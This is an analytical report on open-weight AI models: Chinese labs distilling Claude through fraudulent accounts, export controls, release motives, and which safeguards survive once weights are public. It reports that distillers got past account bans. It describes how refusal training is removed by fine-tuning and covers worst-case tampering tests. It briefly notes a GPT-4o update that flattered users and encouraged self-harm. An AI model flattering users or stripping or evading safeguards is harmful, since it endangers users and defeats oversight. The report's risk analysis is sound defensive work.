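AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

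Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers, which made them harder to spot. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The three labs wanted somewhat different things from Claude. DeepSeek had it grade answers against a list of criteria and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Moonshot concentrated on coding, tool use and controlling computers, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

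Anthropic competes with these companies and has long argued for restricting their access to chips, so it has an interest in this account being believed. It based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this. But according to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

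The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a lab benefited. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the February total, but its models have been at least as prominent as MiniMax's.

After K3's launch, Mowshowitz also collected several signs of Claude in the model itself. One user found that K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. Another noticed that its written reasoning resembles Claude's, for example in ending with decisions about formatting. The researcher Jan Betley reported that K3, like Claude, rates a collapse of the AI bubble as less likely when the question is about investing in Anthropic.

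K3's weaknesses may also be a sign that it learned largely from Claude. It scored 32.2% on a test of writing software exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a model trained on Claude's answers would do poorly here, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and there would be few such answers to copy.

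Each of these signs has another possible explanation. The internet now contains a great deal of text by Claude, and a model can pick up its name and habits from there. Moonshot may have left hacking out of K3's training. Taken together, though, the signs make it hard to believe that Claude had no influence. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation.

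### How much distillation explains

The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. That can't be the main explanation for K3's performance, because Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so Fable's outputs can hardly have affected more than the last stage of training. Moonshot could have trained on the outputs of older Claude models for much longer.

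In a July statement from Anthropic, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but can't make them equal or better. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't think that distillation "or anything like that" could explain away K3's performance. Lambert thinks distillation's contribution was relatively small at most.

The researcher Gavin Leech guessed that distilling Claude accounted for 15% of K3's "outsized benchmark gains". He attributed 7 of those 15 points to using frontier models to select the best of many answers, 5 to having them grade data that Moonshot had generated itself, and only 3 to imitating their outputs. He attributed 25% of the gains to tuning for benchmarks and 20% to cheating on them. These are one person's guesses about the part of the benchmark scores that seemed surprisingly high, so they can't be converted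 into a share of K3's overall ability or into months of progress.

These views are more compatible than they sound. A threefold saving in computing would equal almost six months of the tenfold growth assumed earlier, so distillation could make a large difference to the lag even if most of the work behind K3 was Moonshot's own. But distillation can't replace the rest of that work. To learn long agentic tasks, a model has to practise them through reinforcement learning, which requires a lab to have its own practice environments and a lot of computing. Lambert argued in February that this was already making distillation less important.

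The best evidence that open-weight developers depend on distillation is the delay of Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that closed labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Such safeguards shouldn't delay a flagship if distillation is only a minor convenience. But this is one anonymous source, and a company that is late may prefer to blame its rivals. Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro that same autumn.

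### Chips, owned and rented

The US government bars Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips to China. Chinese labs have got around this partly by smuggling the chips and partly by renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing, but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The second share is larger because the rented chips sit in much bigger clusters. Together, the rented chips have the computing power of roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100s.

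In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control office announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from 19 November anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. A Chinese company could run about two dozen copies of K3 on that many chips, based on Hyperstack's 32-GPU setup, but it couldn't train a successor.

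Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

If China lost all of its rented chips, its computing for advanced training would fall by a third and the computing gap would grow by half. By the formula above, that would add about two months to the lag. ChinaTalk's six-month figure is for America's lead in computing, which is a different quantity.

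Companies differ widely from the average. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told The Business Times that losing all foreign access could lengthen the usual gap between the company's major releases from six months to 12 or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. If no other developer beat K3.1 Pro before July, the open-weight lag would reach ten months simply because time had passed.

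Other developers are less exposed. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek has also been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that works, it would show that Chinese chips can handle training on the largest scale. But Huawei's planned chips are still slower than Nvidia's best, and China can't yet make enough of them. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

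It is also unclear how strictly the government will apply the rule. It will decide on licences case by case, with no stated criteria, and ChinaTalk doubts the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe, and industry insiders say Chinese companies are looking for European and American firms with no obvious ties to China that could rent chips for them.

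Still, Chinese companies are taking it seriously. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Nvidia has also stopped shipping the H200, a less advanced chip it had permission to sell there.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation hurt labs sooner, because labs use other models' outputs mostly to refine a finished base model for updates between major releases. Limits on computing hurt later, when a lab needs a huge training run for its next base model. Open-weight models may therefore trail closed ones by less in the first half of 2027 than they do afterward.

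### Why companies give models away

Chips determine whether a developer can build a strong model, but the developer also has to want to release the weights. Most Chinese labs have the same aim as OpenAI or Anthropic, which is to build the best model they can, according to Lambert, who has visited several of them. Many people assume instead that openness is the Chinese labs' core strategy. The labs started releasing weights because an unfamiliar Chinese company would otherwise have struggled to win users, attention and feedback, particularly in Silicon Valley.

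Ball adds that Chinese labs give up little revenue by releasing their weights, since few people would pay for a second-best model from China. Alibaba's experience supports this. It used to offer its largest Qwen models only through an API, but in July it promised to release the weights of one with 2.4 trillion parameters. Mowshowitz believes Alibaba changed course because its models weren't good enough to compete with closed ones.

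A shortage of chips also gives labs a reason to release their weights. A lab that can't serve all its potential customers loses less by letting other companies host its model, and may be able to charge them for it, as Moonshot tries to do through its licence. Ball therefore calls China's open-weight strategy partly an unintended product of American export controls.

The Chinese government approves of open-weight releases, at least for now. In the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping gave a speech committing China's AI industry to open source and to spreading the technology worldwide. As far as Lambert knew, no senior Chinese leader had publicly taken a position on the subject before. Lambert infers that the government doesn't see serious danger in current models. Ball attributes its approval mostly to "strategic blindness", and Mowshowitz expects the Communist Party to clamp down hard if it changes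 its mind.

Most of these motives are strongest for companies that are behind. If a Chinese lab built the best model, it would have a product that people would pay for and much less need for attention. Moonshot also told investors in July that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, and shareholders may be less keen on giving the product away. So a very short lag could lead developers to close their models, and the supply of open models may be most secure when the lag is moderate.

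A company's past releases are weak evidence of whether it will release its next model openly. Meta has changed its position more than any other developer. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". By early 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation of models closed, but it later said it would eventually release open versions. Baidu, a Chinese search company, dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success.

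### The American return

American companies make the supply of open-weight models less dependent on Chinese policy and on access to foreign chips. Reflection, an American start-up, released its first model, Beam, in the same week that Meta released Muse Spark Open. Lambert estimated that these releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. They left the American models "behind but relevant", after a period in which those models had been largely irrelevant to anyone who needed top performance.

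Meta's release of Muse Spark Open is an example of a company giving away a model it can spare. Lambert thinks it is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already released version 1.3 by the time the open model came out. Meta kept its much stronger Muse Wonder models closed.

Amazon has a different reason to release weights, because it makes money when people run models. It offers Ergo through Bedrock, its model-hosting service, where Ergo runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips. Ron Diamant, a vice president in the chip division, said there was "a miss in the market" because no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model (Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race* (2026)). Amazon can afford to give Ergo away as long as enough users rent its computers, and it says more models are coming.

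American models can attract users without matching the Chinese ones. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open-weight models are adopted far more than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. But if Chinese releases stopped, a buyer who wanted the best available weights would have to accept a longer lag, since Ergo was almost twice as far behind the closed frontier as K3.1 Pro in early December.

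### Whether open weights slow the frontier

Ball also argues that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow progress at the frontier. If a nearly equivalent model is available for little more than the cost of running it, closed labs can't charge as much, so they have less profit to invest in the next model. Investors also expect lower profits in the long run, so they put in less money. Ball thinks a world dominated by open-weight models would end with governments paying for AI as a public service, a prospect he considers dystopian.

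Lambert accepts the economic argument but thinks the effect is good for society. Cheaper models spread AI to more businesses and leave less power with a few labs, and slower progress gives people more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring. He doesn't expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

Mowshowitz thinks open releases also speed up progress in some ways, because everyone can build on them and followers catch up sooner. But he thinks the financial drag would probably outweigh these gains if all frontier models had to be open. Others have pointed out that companies often give software away as infrastructure, as Google does with its Android phone system. Mowshowitz doubts this approach could fund AI at the current scale of investment.

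So far the drag is hard to see. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion the summer K3 came out. K3 also wasn't cheap, and the researcher David Manheim took its price as a sign that computing costs largely determine what AI companies charge, whether or not the weights are open. Ball's argument is more plausible as a prediction of what will happen if the lag keeps shrinking. Even then, open-weight developers who rely on the frontier labs for methods and outputs would have less to follow.

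### The forecast for 3 December

In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, predicted that the lag would shrink to zero. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on about 3 December 2026.

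When the day came, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's calculation.

Dborin doubted the forecast, and the same article contains the best argument against it. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks rose moderately. Open-weight models were mainly catching up in coding, although the headline index suggested they were catching up in general.

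The lag is likely to fall quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line would be a poor model of it even if every benchmark had improved. Methods of catching up become less effective as the follower gets closer. A lab can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet, and after a new one appears, the lab needs time to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result.

Suppose the lag starts at 12 months and its distance from a three-month minimum halves every six months. The lag falls to 7.5 months after half a year and 5.25 after a year. A straight line through the starting and one-year values reaches zero after about 21 months, when the true lag is still 3.8 months. The line fits the first year reasonably well, so someone relying on it would have no warning that the decline is about to stop.

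It would also have predicted a negative lag for January 2027, with open-weight models ahead of closed ones. That could happen, but only if an open-weight lab found something that the leaders don't have, because following faster can only close the gap.

Lambert's "perpetual catch-up" has held up better. In February he thought that by far the most likely outcome was for open-weight models to stay six to nine months behind. He thought they would need a fundamental innovation to win, such as a way to combine separately trained expert models, or training that costs a hundred times less. After K3 he put the gap at three to five months and said that people should raise their odds of China taking the lead outright. He had overestimated the lag, but open-weight models did keep following without overtaking.

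## What a developer can no longer control once weights are public

If open-weight models keep following the closed frontier, each round of releases will put a more capable model beyond its developer's control. The developer of a closed model can update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that none of these options applies to a copy someone else has downloaded.

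### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works unless a user finds a prompt that gets around it | Comes with the weights, but anyone who holds them can remove it |
| Input and output filters | The developer applies them to every request | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use them |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
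| Account bans | The developer can cut off a user | There is no account to ban |
| Later fixes | The developer updates the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but the old one still works |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can stop distributing it but can't recall copies |

Refusal training is the only safeguard in the table that is part of the model itself. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and that behavior is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can therefore alter them to remove the refusals while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. Most people wouldn't have to do this themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically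 to disable their safeguards.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters might make it less safe without noticing.

Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Several developers, including Alibaba and IBM, publish filters that others can run with their models. These can help an honest business avoid accidents and may deter an unskilled troublemaker, but they do nothing against someone who chooses not to install them.

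Some monitoring and bans remain possible, because many people use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company, which can watch and ban its own customers. But a banned customer can switch to another host or rent the hardware to run the model. Users can also evade bans on closed models, as Anthropic found when it tried to stop the distillation of Claude. Still, Anthropic had records of what the banned accounts had asked for, which the developer of a downloaded model never gets.

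A developer can't reverse the release of an open-weight model if something goes wrong afterward. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later.

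### Testing what a model could become

British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Even if K3 had refused, the testers would have learned little about how dangerous it was, because someone else could have removed the refusals. The danger of an open-weight model depends on what a capable person could modify it to do.

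Testing only the released version of a model can miss what it is able to do after modification, as OpenAI's gpt-oss shows. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero, the safest possible result, because it always refused. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than the company's estimate of about 20% for human experts.

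These scores come from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it. They played the role of an attacker with good engineers, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first produced a version that almost never refused requests, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not release the resulting models.

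They compared the modified models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the others. It generally beat the other open-weight models. But on most of the tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss did without the extra training.

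The extra training made no clear difference to hacking ability. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model got through any of the simulated computer networks without hints. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and had little to do with security.

OpenAI calls its threshold for concern "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety advisory group concluded that even the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

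The study's weaknesses could bias its results in either direction. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might have done better. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it consulted outside groups.

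The conclusion also applies only to gpt-oss, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. About a year later, government testers judged K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given a way in, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The method is still useful, but few developers seem to have adopted it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025 and found tests of this kind only for gpt-oss. Some other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

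Readers of a worst-case test need to know what kind of attacker the testers assumed. Zhang proposes that developers specify this before they start, under six headings: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that is safe in the hands of a lone amateur with a month to work may not be safe in the hands of a state laboratory. Testers who leave the attacker vague can also make a result look reassuring by assuming a weak one.

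For the largest models, realistic attackers are fairly well funded, because running and retraining a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes a cluster of expensive GPUs. Tse and colleagues agree but point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. The cost of modifying a model is therefore a weaker barrier than it seems, though each user still has to pay to run the altered version.

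### The argument for lower danger thresholds

Tse and colleagues at Z.ai and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI published their framework in November 2026. Its most consequential proposal is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one.

Roughly, a release is acceptable as long as

attempts at misuse × share that get past the safeguards × harm per success ≤ harm that society can absorb

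Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the safeguards around a closed model stop 90% of attempts at misuse. If the developer releases the weights and the safeguards then stop none, ten times as many attempts succeed, so the harm per success has to be a tenth as large for the release to be equally acceptable. If people also make twice as many attempts because nobody is monitoring them, it has to be a twentieth as large. A model that is acceptable behind an API could therefore be unacceptable as a download.

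Tse and colleagues reach this conclusion by comparing where people use the model, who can use it, what it can do and how well society can cope. A developer can choose who uses a closed model, but an open release reaches everyone at once, from casual users to teams with nearly the developer's own resources. The developer of an open-weight model also has to measure capability differently, by testing, as OpenAI did, for the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights.

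The danger of releasing a model's weights also depends on defences, which can improve. Open-weight models may help defenders repair software faster, and better screening of DNA orders would make some biological attacks harder. A model that is too dangerous to release this year might therefore be acceptable later, if defences improve faster than attackers do.

The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers release green models in full, hold back red ones, and release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users. If a released model turns out to be red, the developer can't undo the release and has to rely on others, such as the websites that host model files.

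A leading open-weight developer endorsed this even though stricter thresholds would mostly constrain companies like Z.ai. But the framework doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be. It recommends that the developer make an overall judgment about its own model, so two companies could follow it faithfully and make opposite decisions about the same release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

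The most promising safeguard that can be built into the weights is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Training a finished model to refuse requests mostly leaves its knowledge intact, and further training can make that knowledge accessible again. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They first searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats, and about 92% of the documents passed. One version of the filter deleted the rest. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the ones it judged harmless. This review took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

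The researchers measured the effect of the filtering with questions about fairly harmless biology related to dangerous work. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to train the missing material back in. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences, which usually failed within a few hundred steps.

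The attack's 300 million tokens added less than 0.1% to the 550 billion the models were originally trained on. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of a few thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right text is probably the larger obstacle. The research dataset used here and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much harder.

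Filtering also failed when O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant passage in the prompt, since the filtered models could then answer correctly, as unfiltered models did. A second defence, applied after training, prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers combined the passage with further training. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore still help with anything that is easy to find online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could search for the same material without the model, but a model can also help by explaining and combining what it finds.

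The result may not apply to the leading models. The models in the experiment were hundreds of times smaller than K3.1 Pro and weak even for their size. The researchers tested them on short questions, not on planning or laboratory work. Larger models may also learn more from whatever traces a filter misses.

OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This is probably because a fact found in 40 documents would still be in about 20 of them after the cut. Filtering seems to work only if it removes nearly everything on a topic.

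Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Facts about a particular virus are precise and come from a small share of the training text. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on any particular document. Researchers have found that filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably make a model resist attacks.

### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

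Moonshot used this approach to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed the material it found on security and on hunting for software flaws from the data for a middle stage of training and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. It kept the general coding material.

K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the problems on xdev-bench-hard, an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the filtering solved 90.5%.

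The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so the drop is a little larger than it looks. The test was also nearly saturated, and a harder one might have shown a wider gap. But an attacker would still have a model that solves about four in five problems and can retry the ones it fails.

General coding skill is the most likely reason for the modest effect. A model finds a security flaw the same way it finds an ordinary bug, by reading unfamiliar code and working out how it could go wrong. To exploit the flaw, it has to write and test more code. Moonshot could remove training on hacking, but it couldn't remove these skills without ruining the product. Biology is different because a model can be excellent at office work and programming without knowing anything about viruses.

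OpenAI's experiment also supports this explanation, since adding hacking practice to gpt-oss hardly improved its hacking. Removing such practice from K3.1 Pro reduced that model's hacking ability only somewhat. Both results suggest that much of a model's hacking ability comes from being good at code and long tasks in general. However, only two models were tested, and gpt-oss may have been too weak to benefit from the practice.

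The two scores also describe K3.1 Pro before anyone else has trained it, so comparing them can't show how hard it would be to restore the knowledge that filtering left out. That difficulty was the main advantage of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. There is reason to doubt it applies here, because public hacking competitions offer plenty of practice material and the model already has the underlying skills.

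The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This goal is limited because the absolute frontier includes closed models, and Moonshot says the best of those are more capable at hacking than K3.1 Pro. An open-weight model can be well below that frontier and still be the best tool attackers can use without being monitored. Even after the filtering, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than K3, so its release increased the hacking capability that people can download.

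Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Filtering that makes a model worse at finding flaws for attackers presumably also makes it worse at finding them for defenders.

### Offering the model before the weights

A developer can sell access through an API first, which gives it time to monitor use, adjust the safeguards and, in principle, cancel the release of the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October, according to Metro Libre. The weights came out 12 days later.

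Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3, citing the risk that people could use it for attack as well as defence. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Giving partners early access can help because they may find problems with the model and can use it to fix software before attackers have it.

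Staged release, in which a developer offers API access before publishing the weights, is less useful for discovering misuse. People who plan to do harm have reason to wait for the weights, especially if they know the weights will be out within two weeks. The developer also sees only how the original model behaves through the API, and the worst cases of misuse will probably come from modified versions. It could partly address this by letting early customers fine-tune the model on its servers and monitoring what they make.

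A delay between launching a model and publishing its weights isn't necessarily a safety measure. When Moonshot AI launched K3 in July, it said it was using the time before the weights came out to work through technical details with hosting companies. In July and again in October, it announced the date by which it would publish the weights. Staging a release is mainly supposed to preserve the option to cancel it, but a company that has promised the weights by a certain date will find it awkward to hold them back.

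Researchers have proposed options between open and closed release that would preserve some of the developer's control for longer. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let customers run the rest, but the constant communication between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also tie the model to particular secure hardware. It might also be possible to encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and K3.1 Pro is tens of thousands of times larger.

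### Unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems. Three concern staged release, and most of the others follow from the weaknesses of filtering and refusal training. For instance, nobody can yet predict whether a model will infer something dangerous from harmless documents. If it can, filtering out every harmful document would not be enough.

Another unsolved problem is how to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures so that its instructions wouldn't work. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with deliberate errors to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models guess answers by making them more familiar with the subject.

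Defences against tampering are difficult to test because there are so many ways to alter a model. A defence that survives one kind of tampering may fail against another, and there is no standard set of attacks that every developer has to try. Casper and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can make a model resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier. They hope, more modestly, to make harmful changes sufficiently laborious.

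Developers also have difficulty tracking what happens to a model after its release. They can hide a watermark in the weights to identify later copies, but common changes such as fine-tuning or rounding the weights can erase it. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone that one model descends from another. Checking every model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, would take millions of comparisons, and the method wouldn't work well on models that combine several parents.

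Companies have limited reason to fund this research, because more durable safeguards cost money, may make the model slightly worse, and mostly benefit people who aren't customers. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten model families. For six, they found mentions of choosing training data with safety in mind, often only a few sentences long, and they found no mention of training a model to resist tampering in any of the ten.

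## Hacking and biology, and how long defenders have

Preparation time is how long a dangerous skill takes to reach an open-weight model after it appears in a closed one. The idea comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. While only closed models have the skill, their developers can filter requests and ban users, and defenders can use the models to find and fix software flaws. Once an open-weight model also has the skill, attackers can use that model without those safeguards.

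For a given skill,

preparation time = date an open-weight model first has it − date a closed model first had it

Defenders usually have more time than the lag at release suggests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at release was 64 days, for instance, but a defender who started work when Claude Fable 5 appeared would have had 148 days before an open-weight model passed it.

Estimates of how long defenders have should also count from models that the public can't use, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

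Defenders lose some of their preparation time because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Attackers also need time. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought K3 would very likely enable huge problems, but not quickly, because AI develops much faster than its users carry out their plans.

In June, before K3, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

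### Why hacking has its own lag

An open model's general lag behind closed models is a poor guide to its lag in hacking, partly because developers choose how much security training to give it. Moonshot removed security material from some of K3.1 Pro's training. Z.ai added security data and practice tasks to GLM-5.3's training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Distillation can also lengthen the hacking lag, because closed models block advanced hacking requests and leave few answers to copy.

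Open-weight models' lag behind closed models can be shorter or longer in hacking than in general capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, but similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Epoch AI found that open-weight models in 2026 lagged by four months in general and by longer in hacking.

These comparisons measure what the models can do, so testers usually switch off closed models' filters. People with ordinary accounts can't do that, so for them the lag overstates how far behind open-weight models are.

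### The British study of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and a long attack on a simulated company network. When the two models were released, it considered them the open-weight models most likely to lead in hacking.

The short tasks included finding flaws and breaking encryption. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for a more experienced practitioner and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

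GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. That held at all four levels of difficulty, although the result at the expert level is not very precise because it had only eight tasks. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The simulated network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

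AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The upper end slightly understates V4 Pro's lag, which must have been more than seven months on the network test. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it came out.

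AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to take the next step or because it loses track of a long job. But Mowshowitz thinks long tasks matter more, because a serious attack is a long task. He adds that the short ones are close to saturation and favour open-weight models.

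He also doubts that the gap shrank much in substance, because closed models were improving faster than in 2025. The open-weight models in the study had also caught up only to closed models from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI cautioned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict when open-weight models would make the same jumps.

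#### What an attack costs to run

At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro.

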